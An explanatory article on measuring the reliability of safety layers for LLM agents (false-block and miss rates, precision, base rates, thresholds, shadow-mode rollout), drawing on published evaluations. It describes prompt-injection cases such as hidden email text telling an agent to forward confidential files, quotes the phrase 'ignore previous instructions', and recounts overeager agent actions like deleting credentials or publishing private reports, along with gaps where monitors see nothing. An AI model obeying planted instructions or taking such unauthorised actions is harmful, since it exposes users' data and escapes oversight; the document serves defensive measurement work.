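# Measuring the reliability of safety layers for LLM agents: false blocks, missed injections, correct-call rates and added delay

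## How a safety layer checks an agent, and the four outcomes of a check

A safety layer for an AI agent is an automatic check on what the agent reads and does. It examines one item at a time, such as a web page the agent has just fetched or a command it is about to run, and returns a verdict of allow, warn, block, or escalate to a person. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have built such checks into their agents. The older method of asking a person to approve each step works badly over long sessions because people stop reading what they approve. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the check in Anthropic's coding agent, calls this "approval fatigue".

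Automatic checks avoid the fatigue of human reviewers, but they make mistakes and take time. Anyone deciding whether to rely on one needs to know how often it blocks harmless work, how often it misses harm, how often its verdicts are right, and how long it delays the agent. To interpret these numbers, they also need to know where the check sits and what counts as one item.

### Agents, tools and tool calls

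A large language model (LLM) on its own only turns text into more text. An LLM agent is an LLM connected to a set of tools. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe tools as functions that either gather information, such as reading an email, or cause side effects, such as making a bank transfer. A control program, called the harness, runs the agent in a loop. It gives the model the user's request and the history so far, and the model either replies with a tool call or declares the task complete. A tool call is a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments, such as `send_email(to, subject, attachment)`. The harness runs the call, adds the result, called the tool output, to the history, and calls the model again.

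So the model has no direct access to the mailbox. It acts through tool calls and receives outside information as tool outputs, both of which pass through the harness. That gives a designer two natural places for a check. An input screen examines content before it reaches the agent, and an action verifier examines a tool call before it runs. Many agents have no other supervision at that moment. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes "little to no human oversight" in its definition of an AI agent.

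### Prompt injection and overeager actions

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that the agent will read, hoping that the agent will follow them instead of its user. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks an agent to go through recent emails and draft replies to meeting requests. One email, which looks like a vendor's inquiry, contains instructions, in white text on a white background, to forward confidential emails to an outside address. The user cannot see this text, but the model receives it with the rest of the email.

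An agent can take an overeager action without any attacker involved. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) uses "overeagerness" for surprising and sometimes reckless steps that go beyond what a reasonable user would expect, taken while the model is still trying to achieve the user's goal. In scheming, the model works toward some goal of its own instead. In one case of overeagerness from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent's fallback was to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.

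Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, treat this as a problem of authorization. In their main example, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder that contains obvious trash, project files, and an old-looking file that is the only copy of the production credentials. An agent that deletes the credentials along with the trash has completed the task but done serious damage. They formally define an action as overeager if the prompt does not authorize it, either explicitly or by implication, and it either changes something in the environment or reads from a sensitive location on a predefined list, such as the SSH key folder. An intention that the agent never acts on does not count.

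An injection contains hostile text that a good enough input screen could find before the agent does anything. With an overeager action, every input may be clean, so the first sign of trouble is the tool call itself. Anthropic adds two further causes, honest mistakes (the agent believes that a shared resource is its own) and a model with goals of its own. An action verifier should block the resulting call whatever the cause.

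Whether a call is harmful depends on the request behind it, so no one can tell from the call alone. Tiffany and colleagues give the example of a tool that sends money. Calling it is correct if the user asked for a refund to a particular person, but it is theft if the user asked for a summary of the inbox. A list of forbidden commands will therefore never be a complete verifier.

### One task from start to finish

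Suppose a user tells an agent to summarize this morning's email and book the meeting Dana wants. The agent's first tool call reads the inbox, which is plainly part of the job, so the verifier allows it.

A dozen messages come back. One of them, apparently from a supplier, contains hidden instructions for the agent to forward a salary spreadsheet to an outside address. The input screen examines the messages before the harness adds them to the history. The agent has not yet taken any harmful action, so the screen has to judge from the text alone whether a message is an attempt to steer the agent. If the screen decides that it is, a strict design withholds the message. Anthropic's screen instead lets the agent read the message but attaches a warning to treat the content as suspect and go back to what the user asked for. Parker (2025) explains in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities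 in Chrome* that the equivalent classifier in Google's Chrome browser prevents actions based on content it has judged to be an attack.

Suppose the screen finds nothing and lets the messages through. The agent mistakes the hidden text for part of its task and proposes a tool call that forwards the spreadsheet. Before the call runs, the action verifier has to compare it with the user's request. Designers disagree about what other information the verifier should receive.

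- Anthropic's verifier gets the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness strips out tool outputs, so that planted text cannot reach the verifier, and also the agent's own prose, so that the agent cannot argue it into a bad verdict.
- Chrome's verifier gets only metadata about the proposed action and no unfiltered web content.
- The reviewer in OpenAI's coding agent Codex gets more. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it receives a compact transcript with the relevant tool outputs and the agent's visible messages, though not its hidden reasoning, and it can run read-only checks of its own.

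The narrow view is enough here, because neither a summary nor a meeting requires sending salaries to a stranger, whatever prompted the call. But if the user had said "do whatever Dana's email asks," the authority for an action would be in a tool output, and a verifier that never receives tool outputs could not check it. Anthropic openly accepts a similar limit in its own verifier, which cannot tell whether the agent looked up a particular job or made it up if the user never named it. When the company added the agent's prose and the tool outputs, the verifier did worse on a test set of overeager actions. Showing it only tool calls let the fewest dangerous actions through but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. A wider view also lets planted text reach the verifier, so the extra context in the OpenAI design carries some risk.

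If the verifier allows the call, the harness runs it and deletes the spreadsheet. If the verifier blocks the call, the agent normally receives the denial with a reason and continues. Codex adds an instruction not to pursue the same result through a workaround. If the verdict is to escalate, the harness holds the action and asks a person, as Chrome does before the agent completes a purchase. Repeated blocks can also lead to escalation. Claude Code returns the decisions to its user after three denials in a row or twenty in a session. Tiffany and colleagues prefer to return every denial to the agent, arguing that escalation shifts the work of enforcement onto the human.

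In the example, the verifier blocks the forwarding. The agent drops it, looks up free times in the calendar, creates the event, and writes its summary.

Without the attacker, the inbox is clean, but another appointment is already booked for the time Dana suggested, and the agent tries to delete it to make room. The input screen has nothing to detect, so only the action verifier can stop the deletion.

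### In-path checks and review after the event

Both checks in this example are in-path, meaning the harness holds the item until the verdict arrives. A safety team can also let everything run and examine the record later. OpenAI does this with its internal coding agents, according to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026). After each session ends, a model reviews it, including the agent's internal reasoning, and passes suspicious cases to human reviewers.

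A later reviewer can see the whole session, including how it turned out, and can take as long as needed because nobody is waiting. The review can lead to a fix that prevents the next incident, but it comes too late to stop the spreadsheet from reaching a stranger.

An in-path check can stop the file from leaving, but the agent has to wait for it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) say in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that their reviewer trades speed for security compared with an agent that has full access. Designers can avoid part of this delay by running the check while the agent is doing other work. Chrome, for example, runs its page classifier while the main model is still planning its next action.

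Some checks run after an agent has acted but before its results are used. When a Claude Code agent hands part of its work to a second agent, a check reviews the second agent's full history of actions before the results return. The check can't prevent any of those actions, but it can warn the first agent before it reads the results.

### The four outcomes

Each item is either harmful or harmless, and the layer either blocks it or allows it. That makes four outcomes.

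| | The item is harmful | The item is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **The layer blocks it** | Correct block | False block |
| **The layer allows it** | Miss | Correct allow |

Papers on classifiers usually call a false block a "false positive" and a miss a "false negative". The layer's correct calls are its correct blocks and correct allows combined. A missed injection is a miss in which the harmful item was a planted instruction or came from one.

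After a false block, the agent often finds another route, and Anthropic says this usually takes a single retry. A miss may do no harm if the agent ignores the planted text, but it may also lead to the loss of a production database.

Warnings and escalations need a convention to fit the table. An escalation belongs with the blocks, because the action has not run and a person has had to stop and review it. Warned content belongs with the allows, because it has reached the agent, except when the screen can only warn. Every injection such a screen recognized would then count as a miss, so it makes more sense to count flags instead of blocks. The result measures detection, not whether the agent heeded the warning. A check that times out has produced no verdict, which is largely why OpenAI reports timeouts to the agent separately from denials.

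The table leaves out actions that the layer never examines. Claude Code allows read-only tools and edits inside the project folder without consulting the verifier's model. Codex sends an action to its reviewer only when the action would cross the boundary of the sandbox, the restricted area in which the agent may work freely. Trębacz and colleagues point out that a model could do harm inside the sandbox in ways that the reviewer never sees. A harmful action of this kind is a miss by the system, though not by the reviewer, which never received it.

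### What counts as one item

The email task, in the version with the attacker, produced seven verdicts.

| Item | Checked by | Verdict | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call: read the inbox | Action verifier | Allow | Correct allow |
| Output: messages with planted text | Input screen | Allow | Miss |
| Call: forward the spreadsheet | Action verifier | Block | Correct block |
| Call: look up free times | Action verifier | Allow | Correct allow |
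| Output: list of free times | Input screen | Allow | Correct allow |
| Call: create the event | Action verifier | Allow | Correct allow |
| Output: confirmation | Input screen | Allow | Correct allow |

Six of the layer's seven verdicts were correct. The input screen missed the only injection it checked, but the action verifier made no mistakes, and no harm was done over the whole task. A vendor could truthfully report any one of these results on its own.

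The number of verdicts also depends on how the harness divides the traffic. If the screen examines the twelve messages separately, it returns fourteen verdicts instead of three. The eleven extra verdicts are on harmless messages, so its share of correct calls jumps even though it missed the same attack. Tool calls have the same problem. When an agent joins several shell commands into one line, Anthropic treats the whole chain as one action.

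There are also larger units. Lim and Neo define a turn as one user prompt plus everything the agent does before it hands back control. A session is a whole conversation, often with many turns and sometimes with several tasks. These units differ widely in size in practice. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from software developers who had agreed to share them, with more than 229,000 user prompts and about 2 million tool calls. That is an average of roughly 9 calls per prompt and 110 per session.

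Suppose a verifier checked all of that traffic and wrongly blocked one harmless call in every 1,000. That would affect about one prompt in 115, and about one session in nine if no two false blocks fell in the same session. The actual share of sessions affected would be lower, because some sessions would have several false blocks. An agent often responds to a denial by trying a variation of the call, which may be wrongly blocked for the same reason.

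Trębacz and colleagues score one of their safety tests by whether the reviewer would reject any action in a harmful run. This gives a layer several chances to catch each attack, so its miss rate will tend to look better per session than per call, while its false-block rate looks worse. The score is fair if the rejected action comes before the damage. If the agent sends out the salary spreadsheet on the third call and the verifier rejects the fifth, the run still counts as a catch, even though the salaries were already public.

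Finally, the false-block rate depends on which calls are counted. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate their deployment with 10,000 actions, of which 720 left the sandbox and went to the reviewer. For the same number of false blocks, the rate is about fourteen times lower when calculated over all the actions than over only those the reviewer judged.

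## The rates that describe a safety layer

Once a team has decided what counts as one item, it can sort the items in a stretch of traffic into the four outcomes and calculate four rates from the counts.

| Rate | Formula | Usual name in papers |
|---|---|---|
| False-block rate | false blocks ÷ (false blocks + correct allows) | False-positive rate |
| Miss rate | misses ÷ (misses + correct blocks) | False-negative rate |
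| Precision | correct blocks ÷ (correct blocks + false blocks) | Precision |
| Correct-call rate | (correct blocks + correct allows) ÷ all verdicts | Accuracy |

The false-block rate covers only harmless items and the miss rate only harmful ones, so neither depends on how common harmful items are. Precision and the correct-call rate mix the two groups, so both change when the share of harmful traffic changes, even if the layer behaves as before. Many papers give recall instead of the miss rate. Recall is the share of harmful items that the layer caught, so a miss rate of 17% is a recall of 83%.

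In "correct-call rate", a call is the safety layer's decision to allow or block something, not an agent's tool call. The rate therefore covers decisions about web pages and emails as well as tool calls.

Different papers also use the same name for rates that count different units. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses "false-block rate" for the share of harmless tasks in which a verifier blocks, at least once, the command that completes the task. The paper's own verifier did this in one of 102 tasks (1.0%), a figure that isn't comparable with a rate per tool call.

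### A worked example

Suppose a verifier judges 100,000 tool calls, of which 100 are harmful. It blocks 0.4% of the harmless calls and misses 17% of the harmful ones, the rates Anthropic published for its coding agent in March 2026.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Blocked** | 83 | about 400 | about 483 |
| **Allowed** | 17 | about 99,500 | about 99,517 |
| **Total** | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

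Precision is about 17%, since 83 of the 483 blocks are correct. The miss rate is also 17%, but only by coincidence. Roughly five out of six blocks stop harmless work. The correct-call rate is 99.58%, because the verifier is wrong on only 417 of 100,000 calls.

A verifier that allows every call would be wrong on the 100 harmful calls and right on all the others. Its correct-call rate would be 99.9%, which is higher than the rate for the verifier that stops 83 harmful actions.

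The correct-call rate gives every error the same weight. Turning on the real verifier corrects 83 errors and introduces 400 new ones. A layer beats "allow everything" on this measure only if it makes more correct blocks than false blocks, which means a precision above 50%. A buyer can therefore learn almost nothing from a vendor's advertised accuracy of 99.58% without knowing how much of the traffic was harmful.

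### Base rates

The share of traffic that is harmful is called the base rate, and people are bad at taking it into account. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this old observation to software that watches computer systems for break-ins. It starts with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who wrongly test positive far outnumber the sick people who correctly do.

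The same calculation works for a safety layer. Write *b* for the base rate, *f* for the false-block rate and *m* for the miss rate. Then

precision = *b*(1 − *m*) ÷ [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*]

The numerator is the share of all traffic that the layer correctly blocks, and the denominator is the share that it blocks for any reason. When *b* is small, 1 − *b* is close to 1, so the false-block rate makes up most of the denominator.

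Axelsson's hypothetical site has a few dozen computers, which write a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day leave traces in ten records each, so 20 records in a million are hostile. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it catches 70% of intrusions at that rate, the share falls only to 58%. If the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, about 2% of alarms are real, even when the detector catches every intrusion. He concluded that such a system is limited by its ability to suppress false alarms, and that false alarms should be compared with the number of intrusions one expects to catch, not with the amount of harmless traffic.

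The next table keeps the verifier from the worked example and changes only the base rate.

| Harmful share of traffic | Precision | Correct-call rate | Correct-call rate if everything is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.5% | 91.3% | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 96% | 97.9% | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 68% | 99.4% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 99.6% | 99.99% |

With these error rates, the verifier does worse than "allow everything" once fewer than about 1 call in 209 is harmful. Across the last three rows, the correct-call rate barely changes, while precision drops from 68% to 2%. The first row matters because half the calls in many test sets are harmful, and precision measured on such a set is a poor predictor of precision on live traffic.

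Precision falls in the same way in tests of actual detectors. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) compares small language models trained to spot prompt injections. The better of two detectors falls from a precision of 0.893 when one text in ten is an injection to 0.070 when one in a thousand is. The other falls from 0.813 to 0.038.

One detector in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), with a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, raises about 12 false alerts for every true one when 2% of agent runs are under attack, a precision of 0.076. Precision rises to 0.117 when the harmless runs are all ordinary ones and falls to 0.039 when they are all easily mistaken for attacks. The false-block rate in the formula is an average over whatever harmless traffic the testers used, so knowing the base rate is not enough to predict precision on other traffic.

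Axelsson's argument needs adjusting for agents, because a person doesn't always review the blocks. He worried that human operators would stop responding to alarms, and he thought most would have lost faith in the system by the time half the alarms were false. If a block goes back to the agent, nobody has to read it, and a precision of 17% may be tolerable. If every block goes to a person for approval, that person gets about five false alarms for each real one, and approval fatigue is a risk again.

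### How common prompt injections are

The worked example assumes an injection rate of 1 in 1,000. In 2026 several groups tried to measure how often injections occur in practice, and their figures differ widely because they counted different things.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang et al., 2026) gives the largest count of injected pages with a clear denominator. It searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and found them on 20,350 pages. Manual review confirmed injections on 9,676 of those pages, or about 1 in every 124,000 addresses searched. The other matches included tutorials and articles about prompt injection. The search could find only wordings close to those on the list, so the true number is higher.

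If an input screen had the error rates of the worked example, only about one in 600 of its flags on such pages would be for a real injection.

Many of the confirmed injections are also not attacks in the usual sense. The most common template is an instruction to return random numbers, and site operators put about 80% of the injections on their own pages, often to keep AI systems away from their content. Google scanned the same archive and found a similar mixture of pranks, attempts to get a business recommended, and instructions for AI systems to stay away, along with a few attempts to steal data or delete files. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

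A much higher figure comes from *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which examined about 1.09 million distinct pages that a browser agent had read while working for its users. All of these pages had set off a classifier or matched suspicious patterns. Three large models voted on each page and confirmed an injection on 58,036 of them, or 5.3%. Because the pages had already been flagged, 5.3% is closer to the precision of the first filter than to a base rate. The share among all the pages the agent read is presumably far lower.

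Neither figure applies directly to other deployments. An agent that handles a public inbox reads whatever strangers send it, while an agent that works in a private code repository may see almost no content from strangers. Overeager actions have a separate base rate, which depends on the agent and its tasks and can't be measured by scanning web pages.

### Thresholds, and what a summary score can hide

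Many safety layers compute a score and then turn it into a verdict. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* documents a typical example, a check that developers can add to their own agents. A model rates its confidence, from 0 to 1, that a tool call or tool output doesn't fit the user's request. The developer sets a threshold (0.7 in the sample configuration), and the check flags any call or output whose score reaches it.

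Raising a detector's threshold reduces false blocks but increases misses, so each rate means little without the other at the same threshold. For example, a layer that blocks everything has no misses.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of harmful items caught against the share of harmless items blocked at every threshold. Researchers often reduce the curve to one number, the area under it (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means that every harmful item scored higher than every harmless one, and guessing at random gives 0.5.

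The AUC gives equal weight to all false-block rates, including rates that few teams would accept, such as 30% of harmless calls. Rates below 1% make up only one hundredth of the curve's width, so a detector could catch nothing in that range and still have an AUC of 0.99.

OpenAI published a table in which something like this happened. The test set had 1,000 synthetic agent conversations, half of them harmful.

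| Model | AUC | Precision when catching 80% | Precision when catching 95% | Share caught at 1% false blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5 | 0.9997 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 99.8% |
| gpt-4.1 | 0.9990 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 99.8% |
| gpt-4.1-mini (default) | 0.9930 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 98.6% |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 0.9431 | 0.982 | 0.695 | 0% |

With gpt-4.1-nano, the detector has an AUC of 0.94, but no usable threshold keeps false blocks to 1%. The other columns show a precision of 0.982 when it catches 80% of the 500 harmful conversations, which means about seven or eight false blocks among the 500 harmless ones, or 1.5%. Evidently a handful of harmless conversations score as high as the clearest attacks. Any threshold low enough to catch an attack also flags all of these harmless conversations, so the detector goes from catching no attacks to catching most of them in a single step.

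Whether a false-block rate of 1.5% is acceptable depends on the traffic. In the worked example, it would produce about 1,500 false blocks alongside 80 catches. Precision would be about 5%, compared with 98% at the same threshold on OpenAI's balanced test set.

The later version of OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* has more alarming numbers, but they are less informative. Three of its four models, including the default, catch 0% at a false-block rate of 1%, with AUCs between 0.95 and 0.99. The test set contained only 97 harmless samples, so a single false alarm already exceeds the 1% limit. The reported catch rate therefore allows no false alarms, and one harmless sample with a very high score can bring it to zero. Precision is above 0.995 throughout, but more than nine-tenths of the samples were harmful, so a check that flagged everything would have had a precision above 0.9.

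AUC can also rank two detectors in the wrong order for use at a low false-block rate. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) tested two generations of Meta's PromptGuard, a small model that detects attempts to override an AI system's instructions. On English text, the old version had an AUC of 0.987 and the larger of the new models 0.980. But at a false-block rate of 1%, the old version caught 21.2% of attacks and the new one caught 97.5%.

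For this reason it is better to set the highest false-block rate that users will tolerate and then compare how many injections each detector catches. *BrowseSafe++*, for example, asked current models to label web pages, half of which contained an injection. On HTML pages, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra falsely flagged 14.3% of the clean pages, and its overall accuracy implies that it missed about 3.5% of the injections. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 falsely flagged 4.0% and missed roughly a fifth. Astra was more accurate on this test, 91% against 88%, but if only 1 page in 1,000 were hostile, Opus would be more accurate and have about three times the precision.

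Chen and colleagues also had to decide how to count refusals. Claude Fable 5.1 declined to label more than a quarter of the pages. Its false-block rate on HTML pages was 6.5% when refusals were excluded and 23.6% when each refusal counted as a flag.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, a layer needs a better model or better information. In an example from Wu and colleagues, an agent runs `make clean && make`, a routine way to rebuild a program. In one project the command deletes old build files, but in another, with a different build script, it deletes the source code. A verifier that receives only the text of the command must give both cases the same score, so no threshold can separate them.

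Wu and colleagues' verifier runs the command in an isolated copy of the workspace and then judges what it did. In a test with harmful behavior hidden inside ordinary tools, 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm with the verifier, compared with at least 35.3% with each of the six existing systems they tried. The verifier wrongly blocked only one of 102 harmless tasks, which suggests that the lower harm rate didn't come from blocking more.

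### Anthropic's March 2026 evaluation of auto mode

The error rates in the worked example come from Anthropic's evaluation of auto mode, a Claude Code setting that replaces the user's approval with automatic checks.

Most tool calls never reach the verifier model. Read-only tools skip it, and so do edits inside the project folder, which a user can review later with version control. Users can also add rules that let particular commands skip it, but auto mode suspends rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code, such as permission for any Python command, because they would exempt the most dangerous calls. The verifier checks everything else, including shell commands, web fetches, calls to outside services, requests to launch more agents, and file operations outside the project.

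The exemption for project edits can cover a large share of an agent's actions. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Code tasks that were deliberately vague about their limits, and 36.8% of the actions that changed anything were project edits that the verifier never judged.

The verifier works in two stages. In the first, the model outputs a single token, yes or no, under an instruction to "err on the side of blocking". If the output is no, the call runs. If it is yes, the same model gets the same input again, but the final instruction now tells it to reason before deciding. This second answer determines whether the call runs. Because only the final instruction changes, the system can reuse most of the computation from the first stage.

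Anthropic tested this on three datasets.

- The real traffic was 10,000 tool calls that Anthropic employees' agents had made in ordinary work. This set gives the false-block rate.
- The 52 real overeager actions came from employees' sessions. Either the employee had refused the action at the time or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set is small because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and somebody has to notice and label it.
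- The 1,000 synthetic exfiltrations were generated attempts to send private data out, for example by posting it to a website, pushing code to an untrusted repository or hiding a password in a web address. Many were disguised.

| | False-block rate, real traffic | Miss rate, overeager actions | Miss rate, synthetic exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

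The second stage reviews only the calls that the first has flagged and can release some of them, so adding it can only lower false blocks and raise misses. On the real traffic, it released about 810 of some 850 wrongly flagged calls. It also released about one in nine of the overeager actions that the first stage had caught. In the worked example, the first stage would flag nearly 8,600 calls with a precision of about 1%, and the second would cut these to 483 with a precision of 17%.

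In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the dangerous action, such as a deletion or a change to shared infrastructure, but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. It found something that looked like consent and did not check whether it covered the action. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, a proposed set of code changes) does not authorize the agent to overwrite the repository's history, and approval of one action does not cover similar actions later. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

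The 0.4% is based on much more data than the 17%, which is nine misses out of 52. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be quite different. The first stage's 6.6% would be about three and a half actions, so it is probably an average over repeated runs. Anthropic also used the 52 actions to tune the first stage and to choose what the verifier should receive, which may make the miss rates look better than they would on new cases. The set also excludes any overeager actions that no one noticed.

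Anthropic does not say whether the 10,000 calls used to measure the false-block rate include those that skip the verifier. If they do, the rate among calls the verifier judged is higher than 0.4%. The evaluation also has no base rate, because the harmless and harmful cases come from separate collections, so the precision in the worked example depends on an assumed base rate.

Anthropic considers the 17% a large improvement for people who had turned off all permission prompts, but arguably a step back for people who review each action carefully. Careful reviewers seem to be rare, though. In a later experiment, Anthropic inserted one clearly dangerous command into the approval prompts of 1,053 paid testers, who caught it 13.6% of the time. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

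Anthropic has also strengthened the verifier since March. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked it with synthetic cases, and the verifier's miss rate on these fell from 12% to 7% after the changes. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic. It also can't be compared with the 17%, which was measured on different cases.

### Weighing false blocks against misses

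The two rows of Anthropic's table are two choices on the same scale, and neither is better in itself. Choosing between them requires a judgment about how bad each error is. If *K* is the number of false blocks that would do as much harm as one miss, then

total cost = false blocks + *K* × misses

with one false block as the unit. For the 100,000 calls of the worked example, the costs are as follows.

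| One miss is as bad as | Allow everything | Both stages | First stage alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 false block | 100 | about 420 | about 8,500 |
| 100 false blocks | 10,000 | about 2,100 | about 9,200 |
| 10,000 false blocks | 1,000,000 | about 170,000 | about 74,000 |

The top row gives every error the same weight, as the correct-call rate does, and doing nothing is best there. The full verifier is the best of the three options when a miss is as bad as about 5 to 780 false blocks. Above that, it would be better to drop the second stage and accept 8,500 false blocks. At a base rate of 1 harmful call in 10,000, both limits would be roughly ten times higher, because each catch would come with ten times as many false blocks.

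By the same reasoning, blocking a single call is the better choice whenever the chance that it is harmful exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + *K*). If a miss is as bad as 100 false blocks, the verifier should stop any call with more than about a 1% chance of being harmful, even though nearly all the calls close to that threshold are harmless. Low precision can therefore result from a sensible choice. Applying the rule literally requires scores that are real probabilities. A model's stated confidence of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of such calls are harmful, and a score that matched the true frequency on a test set where half the calls are harmful would be far too high on live traffic.

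The harm from a false block depends on what happens next. In auto mode, the agent usually has to retry once. In a design that escalates to a person, the block takes someone's attention, and if it stops an unattended job overnight, several hours of work may be lost. The harm from misses varies far more, from an overwritten scratch file to a lost production database, so a single *K* for all traffic is a crude average.

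Designers can avoid this by applying different rules to different kinds of action, as auto mode does. It doesn't check project edits, because a user can usually undo them. Anthropic has since added a category of actions that the verifier should never approve, which includes sending code or secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

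## Measuring false blocks on live traffic

The false-block rate is the easiest of the four rates to measure in a working deployment. Every false block leaves a record, and blocks are usually rare enough for people to read. When nearly all traffic is harmless, the total number of items can serve as the denominator in place of the number of harmless items, so nobody has to label the calls that the layer allowed.

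In the worked example, the verifier blocked 483 of 100,000 calls. Suppose a team reviews a random sample of 100 blocks and finds that 83 stopped harmless work. Then about 401 of the 483 blocks were false, and the false-block rate is 401 ÷ 100,000, or 0.40%. Dividing by the 99,900 harmless calls instead gives the same rate to two decimal places. If the layer blocks harmful calls more often than harmless ones, the false-block rate is at most the share of all calls blocked (0.48%), which the team can calculate without reviewing any blocks.

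### From the first log to enforcement

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber introduces changes to the safety layer on its customer-facing agents. The layer checks the user's request and the agent's final reply, but not tool calls, to stop malicious users and off-topic requests. The same sequence of steps suits an input screen or an action verifier equally well.

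1. Log every verdict with the input the layer received, its score, the version of its model and rules, and what the agent did next. Without the version, a month's rate may be an average over two different layers. The inputs often contain private text, so Uber keeps it only for a redacted sample and deletes it after a fixed period.
2. Run the layer in shadow mode, which means on live traffic but without enforcing its verdicts. A bad rule then costs nobody any work. If the log includes scores, the team can also calculate how many items any other threshold would have blocked.
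3. Label all the would-be blocks, or a random share of them. If reviewers read every block from one tool but only one in ten from another, each false block from the second tool counts as ten.
4. Enforce the verdicts in a small share of sessions before extending them to all. If the team picks these sessions at random, the ones still in shadow mode serve as a comparison group. Uber uses the same frozen set of rules from shadow mode onward and restores the previous set if something goes wrong.
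5. Keep sampling and labeling blocks, because the traffic and the agent will change. Trębacz and colleagues also track how often users override a denial and which commands the reviewer flags most. An override suggests a false block, though users only override the blocks they notice.

Comparing a new layer with the old one can't replace the third step. Pal and colleagues point out that when the two disagree, either could be wrong, so disagreements help find cases worth reading but don't give an error rate. At Uber, a stronger model classifies unlabeled interactions without access to the layer's verdict. Reviewers then examine the cases where this model and the layer disagree and a sample of those where they agree.

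Uber reports a production false-block rate below 1% across its agents, compared with 3.6% on its own benchmark. It also rejects 2.1% of requests unread because they are too long for the safety layer's model. Most of these are presumably harmless, so the production rate can't include them as false blocks, although a user may not be able to tell the two kinds of rejection apart.

A team usually wants the layer it built to pass, so it should decide what result would justify enforcement before looking at the shadow data. Wu (2026), an independent researcher, did this in *Mechanizing the User's Eye* for a detector that checks an agent system's finished reports for fabricated content. The first shadow run on live output exposed a systematic false alarm. After a fix, the detector ran for 26 days without another. Wu then switched on enforcement, and the detector flagged nothing in 12 days.

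Wu reported the precision for those 12 days as undefined, since it was zero divided by zero. The false-block rate was zero, but an accidentally disconnected detector would have the same rate. This is a real possibility, because Wu's enforcing mode silently did nothing at one point during development. Occasionally feeding a layer an item it should block is an easy way to check that it is working.

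### What shadow mode cannot show

In shadow mode a flagged call still runs, so the rest of the log records a session without blocks. A real block changes what happens next. The agent may retry the call, and if the layer blocks the retries too, one false block in the shadow log may become five. The agent may instead give up that line of work and never make later calls that were also flagged in the shadow log.

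*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how far denial counts under enforcement can diverge from those in shadow mode. It ran twelve coding agents on 89 tasks under restrictions that the operating system enforced and the agents couldn't see. Runs that hit the network restriction averaged 10.5 network denials. In shadow mode, the first request would have gone through, and the agent would probably not have made most of the others.

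Shadow and enforced sessions should look alike up to the first flagged call, because the agent has not yet had a denial to react to. Shadow data therefore predicts the share of sessions with at least one block better than it predicts the total number of blocks. Neither figure shows whether the agent would have recovered after a block. Enforcing blocks in a random share of sessions can test this, by comparing how many tasks the enforced and shadow groups finish.

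Enforcement also hides what would have happened if the blocked call had run. The payments company Stripe has this problem with fraud. A PyData talk abstract explains that once Stripe blocks a payment, it cannot observe whether the payment was fraudulent, and that models trained only on the remaining payments would "forget" how to detect fraud. The remedy Manapat describes in *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models* is to add some randomness to the production system's decisions.

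A safety layer could measure false blocks by letting through a small random share of the calls it would have blocked. That might be reasonable for fetching a web page, but not for deleting a database. This is less necessary for agents than for card payments, because a reviewer can often tell from the user's request and the proposed call whether a block was right, while a fraudulent payment may look like any other until the cardholder complains.

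### What to divide by

In Trębacz and colleagues' illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, OpenAI's Auto-review judged 720 actions and denied 7. The denial rate is 0.97% of the actions it judged, or 0.07% of all actions.

| Outcome | Actions | Share of 720 reviewed | Share of all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer denied the action | 7 | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Agent then continued by a safer route | 4 | 0.56% | 0.04% |
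| Agent then stopped and asked the user | 3 | 0.42% | 0.03% |

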